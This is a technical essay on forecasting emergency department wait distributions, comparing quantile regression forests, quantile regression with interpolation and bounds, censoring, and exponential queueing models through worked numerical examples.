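Arora and colleagues' preferred method was the quantile regression forest, a set of decision trees that forecasts a distribution by weighting past outcomes from similar cases. Meinshausen introduced it in 2006 as an extension of the random forest, which forecasts only a mean. The researchers built each tree as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of past patients, with replacement.
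2. Pick a third of the predictors at random. Among these, find the predictor and cut-off that split the patients into two groups whose waits are as close as possible to their own group's mean, measured by squared deviations. An example would be patients under 17 and everyone else.
3. Split each group again in the same way, with a fresh random third of the predictors, and leave any group of fewer than five patients as it is. The final groups are called leaves.

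They repeated this 500 times. To forecast for a new patient, the computer follows the splits down each tree until it reaches a leaf. The past patients in that leaf share the tree's weight equally, so in a leaf of four each gets a quarter. The computer then averages each past patient's weight over all the trees. If wᵢ(x) is the result for past patient i and a new patient with predictors x, the forecast CDF is

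F(y | x) = Σ wᵢ(x)·1{yᵢ ≤ y}

In words, this is the total weight of the past patients who waited at most y minutes.

Suppose there are only two trees. In the first, the new patient lands in a leaf with five past patients, who waited 20, 40, 50, 70 and 110 minutes. In the second, the leaf holds only two of these five, who waited 40 and 110 minutes.

| Past wait (minutes) | Weight in tree 1 | Weight in tree 2 | Average weight | Forecast CDF |
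|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 70 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 110 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The forecast median is 50 minutes, the 0.9 quantile is 110, and the chance of waiting more than an hour is 45%. An ordinary random forest would use the same weights but give only the weighted mean, 66.5 minutes.

All the quantiles come from one CDF, so they can't cross, and none can be negative. The forest also can't forecast a wait longer than the longest in its training data, which is under 14 hours because the researchers had removed all waits of 14 hours or more.

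The forest is closer to least squares than its name suggests, because it chooses its splits by squared deviations from group means and never minimizes the pinball loss. Quantiles are computed only at the end, from the weighted waits. Under the splitting rule, a split between two groups with the same mean wait but different spreads would have no value, even though it could matter a great deal for the 0.9 quantile.

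### What the scores show

Each cell below gives the score in minutes, first at registration and then after the initial assessment. The figures come from the 2020 preprint. In the 2023 journal version, Arora and colleagues again report that the forest gave more accurate distributions and single-number forecasts than the existing methods.

| Method | CRPS | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
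|---|---|---|---|
| Waits in the last four hours | 31.7 / 29.8 | 60.4 / 57.5 | 42.5 / 40.2 |
| Recent waits, best window length | 28.0 / 26.3 | 55.9 / 53.3 | 39.8 / 37.2 |
| Quantile regression | 25.5 / 24.3 | 50.8 / 49.0 | 36.0 / 33.9 |
| Q-Lasso | none | 51.0 / 48.6 | 37.1 / 33.0 |
| Quantile regression forest | 24.8 / 22.4 | 50.1 / 46.6 | 35.1 / 31.5 |

The researchers fitted quantile regressions at eleven levels from 0.05 to 0.95, joined the predicted quantiles with straight lines, and used the shortest and longest waits in the training data as bounds.

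At registration, the forest's CRPS is 22% lower than that of the four-hour window, which American hospitals that publish waits usually use. More than half of that 6.9-minute improvement, 3.7 minutes, comes from choosing a better window length. Quantile regression lowers the CRPS by another 2.5 minutes, and the forest lowers it by a further 0.7. After the assessment, the forest's advantage over quantile regression grows to 1.9 minutes. Arora and colleagues suggest that the new information, such as the triage class, affects waits in ways that a linear formula misses.

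As point forecasts, quantile regression and Q-Lasso are almost equally accurate. Their root mean squared errors at registration differ by 0.2 minutes, and quantile regression's absolute error is 1.1 minutes lower at registration and 0.9 minutes higher after the assessment. Arora and colleagues scored the mean of each forecast distribution on squared error and the median on absolute error, which avoided the mismatch of targets that Gneiting's simulation exposed. Q-Lasso produces only a mean, which is a handicap on absolute error when waits are skewed, yet it still had the lower absolute error after the assessment. That difference may not mean much, since the preprint gives no margins of error for differences this small.

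No method predicted individual waits well. The forest's root mean squared error was 50.1 minutes, compared with a standard deviation of 64.9 minutes for all the waits, so roughly 60% of the variance remained unexplained even with everything the hospital recorded about the patient and the queue.

Forecasting the full distribution instead of only the quantile regression median lowers the CRPS at registration from 36.0 to 25.5, a reduction of 29%. The median's CRPS is the same as its absolute error. By comparison, replacing Q-Lasso with the forest lowers the absolute error by only 5%.

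One of the test patients was a 90-year-old man who registered at 19:39 on 9 April 2018. The forest's single forecast was 110 minutes, and he waited 104. But under the forecast distribution, he had a 20% chance of treatment within 45 minutes and a 40% chance of waiting more than two hours. After his assessment at 19:57, the chance of waiting more than two further hours was 22%. Arora and colleagues propose showing patients these probabilities as green, amber and red bands. The forest's probabilities for the three bands were slightly more accurate than those of classifiers trained only for that task.

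Coverage was close to the stated levels for quantile regression, the forest and the rolling window of the best length. But good coverage alone is weak evidence of a good forecast. The rolling window gives the same distribution to everyone who arrives in the same hour, whatever their age, and its CRPS is 2.5 minutes worse than that of quantile regression. The coverage figures also average over all patients and stop at the 0.95 level, so they can't show whether the forecasts were too low on busy evenings, or how well they described the longest 5% of waits. The forest's CRPS values for individual patients were much larger when the waits were very long.

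A good distribution doesn't necessarily change a decision. Arora and colleagues simulated a day on which 318 patients chose between this hospital and another in the same region. The average wait was 87 minutes when everyone went to the nearer hospital, and about 35 minutes when patients chose the one with the lowest mean total of travel and waiting time. Choosing by the 0.75 or 0.95 quantile of the total also gave about 35 minutes, so quantiles didn't improve on the mean in this exercise. However, the simulation used the forest's single forecasts as the true waits, which removes most of the uncertainty a cautious patient would guard against.

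### The missing least-squares distribution

Q-Lasso has no CRPS in the table because Arora and colleagues didn't build a distribution from it. They explain that standard errors are difficult to estimate for this type of regression, and that intervals for waits can't include negative values. Neither problem seems to rule out building one. An analyst could forecast waits for patients not used to fit the model, record each residual (the actual wait minus the forecast), and add each residual separately to every new forecast. If the residuals were −40, −10, 0 and 90 minutes, a forecast of 60 minutes would become four equally likely waits of 20, 50, 60 and 150 minutes. The analyst could set any negative waits to zero. The skew comes from the residuals, so this method doesn't need to assume a normal distribution.

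The absolute errors in the table allow a rough estimate of the CRPS that Q-Lasso would have had. When a forecast distribution is correct, its average CRPS is about 0.7 times the mean absolute error of its median. The ratio is 0.71 for a normal distribution and 0.72 for an exponential one, and at registration it is 0.71 for both quantile regression and the forest. Multiplying Q-Lasso's absolute errors by 0.71 gives a CRPS of about 26 minutes at registration and 23 after the assessment, compared with 25.5 and 24.3 for quantile regression.

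The true figures could well be higher, because a single collection of residuals gives every patient's forecast the same spread, while waits probably vary more when the department is busy. Quantile regression can represent that difference, and keeping separate residuals for short and long forecasts would partly capture it. Still, the guess is close enough that either approach could turn out to be better. The study is good evidence that a distribution based on predictors beats a rolling window, but it doesn't show that a hospital needs quantile methods to get one.

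### Hospital studies since then

Later studies have mostly gone back to predicting a single number for the wait. Walker, Jiarpakdee and colleagues (2023), in *Emergency medicine patient wait time multivariable prediction models*, compared methods at twelve Australian departments and found that random forests and linear regression were the most accurate, while rolling averages underestimated waits. Guo and colleagues also found that tree-based methods were the most accurate for most queues at their Beijing hospital, and that the number of people in the queue was the strongest predictor. *How long until I am seen, doc?* (2025) uses routine records to predict individual waits in children's emergency care, to help manage families' expectations.

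Hong Kong's 18 public hospitals publish the 0.95 quantile of waits over the previous three hours. Zou, Zhang and colleagues, in *Impact of announced wait time information on emergency department overcrowding mitigation* (2026), simulated three of the city's departments and compared this figure with five other practical forecasts. Linear regression and a neural network had the lowest root mean squared error. This measure penalises a 0.95 quantile for being well above most waits, even though it is meant to be. But the simulated patients chose the department with the lowest total of travel time and published wait, and a typical wait is more useful for that choice than a near-worst one.

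The Hong Kong study also examines how published forecasts change where patients go and therefore how long the queues are, which a test on old records can't show. When forecasts were perfect and every walk-in patient followed them, the average wait fell from 78 to 56 minutes. If enough patients followed inaccurate forecasts, waits became longer than with no published forecast.

Vallée (2026), in *Patient-level, Temporal, and Dynamic Operational Indicators*, used logistic regression to estimate the probability that a visit would last more than eight hours, rather than estimating a mean or quantile. At the French hospital he studied, 19.6% of 41,431 visits lasted that long. Given one long visit and one shorter one, the model gave the long visit a higher probability 76% of the time with information from arrival, and 80% of the time once it included the delays before triage and the first contact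 with a doctor. This approach is sensible when only one threshold matters, but it gives a single point of each patient's CDF, so a hospital also interested in four hours would need a second model.

### Patients who leave before treatment

Some patients leave before seeing a doctor. If one leaves after 90 minutes, the hospital knows only that the full wait would have been longer, and statisticians call such an observation censored. At the three Hong Kong departments, 2.74% of patients left without seeing a doctor in 2019.

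Researchers often exclude patients who leave without being seen. Mahboub Farimani, Karim and colleagues (2024) reviewed 34 models in *Models to predict length of stay in the emergency department* and list this among the reasons for exclusion. Vallée kept such visits when their length was valid. That is reasonable for total time in the department, because the visit ended when the patient left, but it would be a mistake for the wait until treatment. Arora and colleagues required complete records, so patients with no treatment time presumably dropped out of their data.

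Suppose that, of the ten invented patients, the one who would have waited 330 minutes leaves after 90.

| What the analyst does | Mean | Median | 0.9 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the full wait | 70 | 35 | 110 |
| Leaves the patient out | 41 | 30 | 110 |
| Counts 90 minutes as the full wait | 46 | 35 | 90 |
| Passes the patient's weight to longer waits | 48 | 35 | 110 |

In the last row, the patient's weight of 0.1 is split equally among everyone who waited longer than 90 minutes. Only one patient did, so the 110-minute wait counts double. Both quantiles are now correct, and any missing wait above 90 minutes would leave the median at 35. The mean is still far too low, because the data don't show how much longer than 90 minutes the missing wait would have been.

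Censored quantile regression extends this idea to forecasts with predictors. In a version that Stephen Portnoy published in 2003, the analyst fits the quantile lines from the lowest level upwards. A patient who left counts as an ordinary observation until the line reaches the time of departure, at some level c. For each higher level τ, the method splits the patient in two. A share

(τ − c) / (1 − c)

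stays at the time of departure, below the line, and the rest goes to some enormous wait, above every line. If the patient left at what was the 0.8 quantile for similar patients, then at the 0.9 level half of the weight is below the line and half above. This is the probability that a wait already known to exceed the 0.8 quantile is below the 0.9 quantile. The size of the enormous wait makes no difference to a quantile line, whereas in least squares its squared error would swamp everything else.

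The method assumes that patients who leave would otherwise have waited about as long as similar patients who stayed. This assumption is doubtful in an emergency department. Vallée notes that leaving was more common in the least urgent classes, and a model can allow for this by including the triage class. But within a class, the patients who leave may be those who see others keep going ahead of them. The method also cannot estimate quantiles beyond the point where nearly everyone has either begun treatment or left.

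The omission would matter most if everyone who left would have waited longer than any forecast. At the Hong Kong rate of 2.74%, a 0.9 quantile that is correct for the patients who stayed would then have coverage of 0.875 among all patients, which is a small error. A 0.99 quantile would have coverage of 0.963, so 3.7% of patients would exceed it instead of 1%.

Incomplete records could cause a similar problem. Arora and colleagues observe that staff who record many details under pressure are more likely to leave gaps, so the 23% of visits that the researchers removed may come disproportionately from the busiest hours, when waits are long. The 2018 test data went through the same cleaning as the training data, so coverage in that year would look good whether or not the removed visits had longer waits.

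## From eleven quantiles to a full distribution of waits

For each patient at the British hospital, the quantile regressions predicted eleven quantiles, at levels from 0.05 to 0.95. These don't give the chance of waiting more than four hours, and the CRPS requires a whole CDF. Arora and colleagues therefore joined the points with straight lines and used the shortest and longest waits in the training data as the distribution's lower and upper bounds. They then drew 1,000 random waits from each patient's distribution. Most of this procedure is harmless, but the choice of upper bound can change the mean by a quarter.

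An invented patient makes the effects easy to measure. Suppose this patient's true distribution is exponential with a mean of 60 minutes, so that F(y) = 1 − exp(−y/60) and the quantile at level τ is −60·ln(1 − τ). Suppose also that the model predicts all eleven quantiles exactly:

| Level | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
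| Minutes | 3.1 | 9.8 | 17.3 | 25.9 | 35.9 | 41.6 | 47.9 | 63.0 | 83.2 | 113.8 | 179.7 |

Any error in the finished distribution then comes from the way the forecaster built it.

### Sorting quantiles that cross

Separately fitted quantiles can cross, as two of the lines for Belgian food spending did at low incomes. Suppose the model had predicted 50 minutes at level 0.55 and 46 minutes at level 0.65. Then 65% of waits would be at most 46 minutes and only 55% at most 50, so the probability of a wait between 46 and 50 minutes would be −10%.

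The usual fix is to sort the predictions, so that 46 goes to the lower level and 50 to the higher one. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007) call this method rearrangement in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*. They prove that the sorted curve is never further from the true quantile curve than the original, whether distance is measured by absolute errors, squared errors or other powers. The result holds for any sample size and any estimation method, even if the model is wrong.

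Two levels are enough to show why. Let a and b be the true quantiles, with a < b, and let x₁ and x₂ be the crossed predictions, with x₁ > x₂. Swapping them lowers the sum of squared errors by

(x₁ − a)² + (x₂ − b)² − (x₂ − a)² − (x₁ − b)² = 2(b − a)(x₁ − x₂)

which is always positive. Here the true quantiles are 47.9 and 63.0, so the swap takes about 121 off a total of 293. Sorting a longer list is a series of such swaps between neighbours.

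Sorting also lowers the total pinball loss, by an amount that doesn't depend on how long the patient waits. The pinball loss of a forecast x at level τ is τ(y − x) plus the amount, if any, by which x exceeds the outcome y. Swapping the forecasts at levels τ₁ and τ₂ doesn't change the sum of the second terms, so it lowers the total loss by (τ₂ − τ₁)(x₁ − x₂), or 0.4 minutes here. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) proves the general result for any grid, and *CRPS Learning* (2021) recommends always sorting in practice.

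*Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only an unweighted total. Suppose a hospital gives errors at level 0.55 double weight, and the patient waits 60 minutes. Sorting then raises the loss from 20.1 to 21.9, because it moves the forecast with double weight further from the actual wait.

Sorting can also worsen coverage. If the patient waits 48 minutes, the original 0.55 forecast was above the wait and the 0.65 forecast below it, and sorting reverses this. One forecasting method raises each forecast when the outcome is above it and lowers it when the outcome is below it. For this method, *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) constructs a repeating sequence of eight outcomes for which the forecasts have the right long-run coverage before sorting but not after. The in-sample guarantee that about a share τ of outcomes lies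 below each regression line also applies only before sorting.

One alternative to sorting is to replace crossed predictions with their average, which would give 48 minutes at both levels and so a 10% chance of waiting exactly 48 minutes. Chernozhukov and colleagues prefer sorting because quantile curves are usually steep, and sorting did significantly better in their simulation. Another alternative is to fit all the lines together under a constraint that they don't cross. But *Fused LASSO as Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2024) notes that this constraint may hold only for the data used in fitting, and reports that sorting improved the forecasts of almost every method tested.

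But the improvement can be small. *Crossing penalised CAViaR* (2025) found that sorting did little to improve traditional quantile estimators, and attributed this to misspecified models. That fits the formula above, in which the improvement is proportional to the size of the crossing, however wrong the two predictions are. Chernozhukov and colleagues treat crossing that persists in large samples as a clear sign that the model's formula is wrong, and advise analysts to try a more flexible one.

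Arora and colleagues don't mention crossing, but with eleven separate regressions and hundreds of thousands of patients, it probably happened for some patients. Their random draws may have repaired it. If a computer picks quantile levels at random and reads the corresponding waits off a crossed curve, those waits form a valid distribution. This is how Chernozhukov and colleagues first arrived at rearrangement.

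### Joining the points

Between neighbouring quantiles q₁ and q₂, at levels τ₁ and τ₂, a straight line gives

F(y) = τ₁ + (τ₂ − τ₁)·(y − q₁)/(q₂ − q₁)

For the invented patient, 100 minutes is a little over halfway from 83.2 to 113.8, so the estimated chance of waiting at most 100 minutes is 80.5%. The true chance is 81.1%.

The density is the slope of the CDF, which here is (τ₂ − τ₁)/(q₂ − q₁). This slope doesn't depend on y, so a straight line spreads the probability uniformly between the two quantiles. Each minute from 83.2 to 113.8 gets a probability of 0.33%, whereas the true density falls from 0.42% to 0.25% per minute over that interval. The straight lines therefore put the probability slightly too far to the right in every interval. The effect is greatest where the quantiles are far apart. For example, the constructed 0.9 quantile is 146.8 minutes, while the true one is 138.2.

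To draw a random wait, the computer picks a level between 0 and 1 at random and finds the wait at that level. A level of 0.8 gives 98.5 minutes. Arora and colleagues used their draws to calculate the CRPS in a form equivalent to the integral:

CRPS = E|Y − y| − ½·E|Y − Y′|

Here y is the actual wait, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the draws to the actual wait. The second lowers the score according to the spread among the draws, so that forecasters aren't penalized too heavily for reporting real uncertainty.

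A step function is a cruder way to join the points. Alexander, Han and Meng (2021), in *Static and Dynamic Models for Multivariate Distribution Forecasts*, trace it to a 1982 paper by Koenker and Bassett. Any level between two grid levels takes the quantile of the lower one. A tenth of patients like the invented one would then wait exactly 83.2 minutes, and none would wait between 83.2 and 113.8. The chances of waiting at most 84 minutes and at most 100 minutes would both be 85%.

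This step function moves the probability in each interval to its lower end, which reduces the mean to 49.2 minutes. It needs no upper bound, because it assigns a wait of exactly 179.7 minutes to the 5% of patients who wait longest. Moving the probability to the upper ends instead, with a bound of 840 minutes, gives a mean of 99.5 minutes. Joining the points with straight lines gives the average of these two means. Alexander and colleagues also describe kernel smoothing and cubic curves that preserve the order of the points, and choose the cubics for their forecasts of financial prices.

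### Why uniform is the least informative choice

A theoretical argument also supports straight lines. The entropy of a density f, −∫ f·ln f, measures how spread out the distribution is. Among all distributions that agree with the known facts, the one with maximum entropy adds the least further information. Gupta, Ehsani and colleagues (2021) use this argument for a uniform density between quantiles in *Computing Accurate Probabilistic Estimates of One-D Entropy from Equiprobable Random Samples*, and Bajgiran, Mardikoraem and Soofi (2020) derive the uniform density as part of a more general theory in *Maximum Entropy Distributions with Quantile Information*.

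The proof is short. The quantiles and bounds divide the range into intervals, and they fix the probability pₖ of each one. The entropy of the whole distribution is

−Σ pₖ·ln pₖ + Σ pₖ·Hₖ

where Hₖ is the entropy of the distribution within interval k. The first sum is already fixed, so the forecaster can only choose each Hₖ. For any density g on an interval of width B,

H − ln B = ∫ g·ln(1/(gB)) ≤ ∫ g·(1/(gB) − 1) ≤ 0

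because ln z is never more than z − 1. The entropy within an interval is therefore at most ln B, and the uniform density, g = 1/B, reaches that limit. *A Probabilistic Upper Bound on Differential Entropy* offers a picture for a closely related problem: thread a loose string between pegs that mark the limits on the CDF, then pull it tight. The string forms straight segments.

The maximum-entropy argument depends on the scale, because a density that is uniform in minutes isn't uniform in log minutes. An analyst who fits quantiles to log waits and interpolates linearly between them on that scale gets a different distribution with an equally good maximum-entropy justification.

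Maximizing entropy also cannot determine the upper bound. With a bound of b minutes, the top interval contributes 0.05·ln(b − 179.7) to the entropy, apart from a constant, and this grows without limit as b increases. Bajgiran and colleagues say that an open-ended range needs either chosen end points or additional information, such as a mean.

Knowing that the mean is 60 minutes would improve the forecast a great deal. The maximum-entropy density would then fall exponentially within each interval, at the same rate in all of them, and the forecaster would need no upper bound. For these eleven quantiles, the result is exactly the true distribution. That exact match depends on the true distribution being exponential, but a forecast that uses the mean will at least have the right mean. A least-squares regression could supply the mean to complement the quantile regression.

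### Closing the ends

The lower end is easy, because waits are bounded at zero and the 0.05 quantile is only 3.1 minutes, so any error there is small. A linear regression can predict a negative 0.05 quantile for some patients, and the forecaster then has to raise it to zero.

The upper end is harder. The table compares two possible bounds, and the step function, with the truth.

| | True distribution | Lines, bounds 0 and 840 | Lines, bounds 0 and 300 | Step function |
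|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (minutes) | 60.0 | 74.4 | 60.9 | 49.2 |
| Standard deviation (minutes) | 60 | 117 | 60 | 45 |
| 0.99 quantile (minutes) | 276 | 708 | 276 | 180 |
| Chance of over 240 minutes | 1.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| Chance of over 300 minutes | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0 | 0 |

A bound of 840 minutes, or 14 hours, makes the mean 14.4 minutes too high. The straight lines below the 0.95 quantile account for 0.9 minutes of this, and the top interval accounts for the other 13.5. That interval spreads its 5% probability evenly from 179.7 to 840 minutes, which gives an average wait of 510 minutes, but patients who wait longer than 179.7 minutes actually wait 240 on average. Raising the bound by an hour adds 1.5 minutes to the mean. Joining the last two points on a log scale would help only a little, lowering the estimated chance of waiting over 240 minutes from 4.5% to 4.1%.

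The bound of 300 does so well because, under the exponential distribution, patients wait another 60 minutes on average however long they have already waited. A uniform density starting at 179.7 minutes has its average halfway along the interval, so to match those 60 minutes the interval should be 120 minutes wide and end at 299.7. But a forecaster would have to know the true distribution to work this out. The bound also gives waits over 300 minutes zero probability, although about one patient in 148 waits longer than that.

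### The longest wait in the data

The longest wait in the training data is a convenient upper bound, but it depends on how many patients the hospital has recorded. For n independent exponential waits with a mean of 60 minutes, the shortest averages 60/n. The average gap to the second-shortest is 60/(n − 1), and so on up to an average gap of 60 between the last two. The expected maximum is therefore

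60·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ 60·(ln n + 0.577)

The maximum is about 449 minutes for 1,000 patients and 791 for 300,000, rising by 138 minutes with each tenfold increase in patients. With these maximums as bounds, the constructed mean would be 64.6 minutes for the smaller sample and 73.1 for the larger one. More data makes the constructed distribution worse here, even though it should make the eleven predicted quantiles more accurate.

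The maximum also comes from a single record, which may be wrong. If a nurse forgets to enter the start of a treatment until the end of a shift, that entry could set the upper bound for every later patient. Arora and colleagues' 14-hour cut-off keeps their bound below 840 minutes, but they don't report the longest wait that remained.

Using the same upper bound for every patient causes a further problem. Suppose a second patient's wait is exponential with a mean of 20 minutes, perhaps because the department is quiet. This patient's quantiles are all a third of the first patient's, and the 0.95 quantile is 59.9 minutes. With an upper bound of 840 minutes, the constructed mean is 38.8 minutes, almost twice the true one. The constructed chance of waiting over four hours is 3.8%, not much below the first patient's 4.5%, while the true chances are about six in a million for the second patient and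 1.8% for the first. The regression correctly predicts that the second patient will be seen much sooner, but the shared bound removes most of that difference from the tail.

Gupta and colleagues nevertheless recommend the sample minimum and maximum as bounds, which worked well in their tests. But they were estimating entropy, and they used a much finer grid, with one interval for every four observations. With 1,000 observations, that leaves only 0.4% of the probability above the highest quantile. For exponential data, the sample maximum is an almost ideal upper bound when about four observations lie above the highest quantile, because it gives the top interval about the right average. At the British hospital, by contrast, 5% of the training patients, or more than 10,000 people, would lie above the highest quantile.

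### What the bound leaves alone

A rough upper bound can be defended because it affects only the top 5% of the distribution. The eleven quantiles and every point between the 0.05 and 0.95 levels are the same whatever the upper bound, and the lower bound can affect only waits below 3.1 minutes. For the invented patient, either upper bound gives a 52.7% chance of waiting at most 45 minutes, against a true 52.8%, and a 14.1% chance of waiting over two hours, against a true 13.5%. Arora and colleagues use these two thresholds to separate their green, amber and red bands, so the upper bound does not affect the band probabilities as long as the patient's 0.95 quantile is above two hours.

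The CRPS changes little as well. If the true CDF is G and the forecast is F, the expected score is

∫ G(1 − G) dz + ∫ (F − G)² dz

The first term is the score of a perfect forecast, which is 30 minutes for this patient. The second is the penalty for getting the distribution wrong. Above the 0.95 quantile, F and G are both between 0.95 and 1, so their squared difference is at most 0.05², or 0.0025. The penalty is 0.36 minutes with a bound of 840 and 0.01 with a bound of 300, for expected scores of 30.36 and 30.01. The forecast with a bound of 840 more than doubles the chance of a four-hour wait, yet its score is only about 1% worse than perfect and is better than the step function's 30.56.

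The defence is therefore correct for the CRPS and for coverage at the eleven levels, but it means that neither check would reveal a bad bound. In a close comparison, even a small penalty can matter. With a bound near 14 hours, the penalty could explain about half of the 0.7 minutes by which quantile regression trailed the forest at registration.

The mean is more affected. If the constructed means had all been 10 minutes too high, quantile regression's root mean squared error would have been about a minute higher, yet the method roughly matched Q-Lasso, which estimates the mean directly. Perhaps the longest training wait was well below 14 hours, or perhaps an upward bias helped because waits in 2018 were longer than the earlier years suggested.

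### Adding levels near the top

In *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP*, Browell and Fasiolo (2021) forecast electricity demand and give two conditions for fixed bounds, that the outcome should have real limits and that the outermost levels should be close enough to 0 and 1. Waits meet both conditions reasonably well at the lower end, but at the upper end they have no real limit and a level of 0.95 isn't close enough to 1. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) similarly say in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that filling in between forecast quantiles is straightforward but extending beyond the outermost ones is unreliable.

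A hospital with enough data can forecast a higher quantile. Alexander and colleagues suggest concentrating quantile levels in the tails, which are harder to fit than the centre. Adding the exact 0.99 quantile, 276.3 minutes, to the invented patient's grid lowers the constructed mean from 74.4 to 63.6 minutes, with the bound still at 840. The chance of waiting over 240 minutes falls from 4.5% to 2.5%. High quantiles are imprecise in small samples, but with 270,000 exponentially distributed waits, the standard error of the 0.99 quantile would be only about a minute. With predictors in the model, the error would be larger for some patients, though probably not large enough to cancel the benefit.

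Even with the extra level, the last 1% of the probability is spread evenly from 276 to 840 minutes, so the estimated chance of waiting over eight hours is 0.6%, about 19 times the true figure. To estimate probabilities that small, a forecaster needs a formula for the tail, such as those that epidemic and power-grid forecasters fit beyond their outermost quantiles.

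## Named distributions against quantiles: an American hospital and supercomputer queues

A named distribution, such as the exponential or log-normal, has a fixed formula and a few parameters. If a patient's wait is exponential, its mean is enough to give every quantile and the chance of any wait, including waits longer than any on record. A log-normal wait needs two numbers, the mean and standard deviation of the log wait. A forecaster who knows which formula applies doesn't need eleven quantiles, straight lines between them or an upper bound. But the formula may be wrong, and more data won't correct it.

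### Why queues produce exponential waits

The case for exponential waits comes from queueing theory. Take one doctor who sees patients in order of arrival. If a patient waits 30 minutes and then needs 12 minutes of treatment, and the next patient arrives 10 minutes after the first, the next patient waits 30 + 12 − 10 = 32 minutes. In general,

next wait = max(0, W + S − A)

where W is the previous wait, S the treatment time and A the gap between the two arrivals. Applying this rule repeatedly shows that, in the long run, the wait has the same distribution as the highest point of a random walk that starts at zero and moves by S − A at each step. The walk drifts downwards, because a doctor who can keep up needs less time per patient, on average, than the gap between arrivals.

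To rise above 100 minutes, the walk must first rise above 60 and then climb another 40. If single steps are small compared with these distances, the second climb is like a new walk from zero, so

P(W > 60 + 40) ≈ P(W > 60)·P(W > 40)

Only an exponential distribution has this property for every pair of distances. When the doctor is almost always busy, waits are long, so the steps are small by comparison.

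Kingman (1962) proved the result for a single server in *On Queues in Heavy Traffic*. Let ρ be the mean treatment time divided by the mean gap between arrivals. As ρ approaches 1, the distribution of (1 − ρ)W approaches an exponential. The wait W is multiplied by 1 − ρ because it grows without limit. For example, if gaps average 10 minutes, treatments average 9.5 minutes and both are exponential, the mean wait is about 3 hours. If treatments average 9.75 minutes, it is more than 6 hours. Kingman's conditions are fairly weak, and the gaps between arrivals don't have to be independent.

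Emergency departments have many doctors and don't treat patients in order of arrival. Köllerström (1974), in *Heavy traffic theory for queues with several servers. I*, extended the exponential limit to several servers. The order of treatment is a bigger problem. *Queue Disciplines in Heavy Traffic* shows that other orders can lead to many different distributions, all mixtures of exponentials, although the plain exponential is fairly robust. A mixture can have a much longer tail than a single exponential with the same mean. If waits are exponential with a mean of 20 minutes for half the patients and 100 minutes for the other half, the overall mean is 60 minutes and the chance of waiting over four hours is 4.5%. Under a single exponential with that overall mean, the chance is 1.8%. The exponential limit also fails when treatment times are heavy-tailed enough. Cohen (1998), in *A heavy-traffic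 theorem for the GI/G/1 queue*, derived a different limit for service times with Pareto-type tails and a tail index between 1 and 2, which means infinite variance.

Kingman's exponential also describes a customer who knows nothing about the current queue. Thiongane, Chan and L'Ecuyer (2016), in *New history-based delay predictors for service systems*, give the standard formula for one who does. With C people already waiting and s servers who each complete μ customers an hour, the expected wait is

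(C + 1) / (sμ)

With 12 people waiting and three doctors who each treat two patients an hour, a new arrival's expected wait is 13/6 hours, or 130 minutes. If treatment times are exponential, the wait is the sum of 13 independent exponential times, and its standard deviation is 130/√13, or 36 minutes. An exponential distribution with the same mean would have a standard deviation of 130 minutes. So a model that uses queue length as a predictor may need a different distribution from one that doesn't.

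Thiongane and colleagues note that the queue-length formula is optimal for a simple queue but doesn't extend to systems with several queues and types of customer. They also tried a method with no formula, which averages the waits of earlier customers who found the same number of people ahead of them. In simulations of a single queue, this method was very close to optimal.

### Exponential waits at an American hospital

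Gürlek and colleagues tested the exponential distribution on more than 190,000 visits to a large academic emergency department between 2016 and 2019. The median wait, from entering the department to getting a bed, was 52 minutes. Their predictors were the patient's age, sex, race and main complaint, and the time of day and week. They don't list any measure of how crowded the department was, so an exponential is easier to justify here than at the British hospital, where Arora and colleagues knew how many patients were at each stage of a visit. Even when Gürlek and colleagues grouped patients by arrival time alone, exponential curves fitted the waits in each group well.

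Their plain exponential regression sets the rate, which is one divided by the mean wait, to

λ = exp(xβ)

where xβ is a weighted sum of the predictors. The exponential function keeps the rate positive. Each predictor therefore multiplies the mean wait by some factor, and it multiplies every quantile by the same factor. The standard way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the coefficients that make the observed waits most probable by maximizing

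Σ (ln λᵢ − λᵢyᵢ)

For n patients with the same rate, the slope of this sum is n/λ − Σyᵢ, which is zero when 1/λ is their average wait. Like least squares, exponential regression therefore estimates a mean, and the rest of the distribution follows from that mean through the exponential formula. For the ten invented waits, the fitted mean is 70 minutes, which implies a median of 49 and a 0.9 quantile of 161, compared with 35 and 110 in the sample.

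The boosted model is more flexible. Boosting adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones, so the effect of age, for example, can differ between morning and evening. Gürlek and colleagues use the fact that the fourth root of an exponential wait is close to normally distributed. They split the training data in half, estimate the mean from one half and use it to estimate the spread from the other. They then swap the halves and average the two results.

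The normal approximation is close but puts the upper quantiles too high. For an exponential wait with a mean of 60 minutes, it gives a 0.95 quantile of 185 minutes instead of 180, and a 0.99 quantile of 302 instead of 276. For any true exponential, the fourth root has a standard deviation equal to 28% of its mean. The boosted model estimates the two separately, so it can depart from the exponential shape, which may explain some of its advantage.

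Gürlek and colleagues trained each model on one year and tested it on the next. They also forecast treatment times, from getting a bed to discharge or admission, using the log-normal distribution. Earlier studies had found that this distribution fits service times well, though no theorem like Kingman's supports the choice. In the plain log-normal regression, both the mean and the standard deviation of the log time depend on the predictors. The table shows how much lower each model's CRPS was than that of a quantile regression forest, the method that did best on the British data.

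| Model | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits, plain exponential | 0.95% | 5.1% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Waits, boosted | 4.3% | 8.3% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Treatment times, plain log-normal | 5.7% | 6.7% | 9.0% | 7.0% |
| Treatment times, boosted | 6.9% | 7.4% | 13% | 8.8% |

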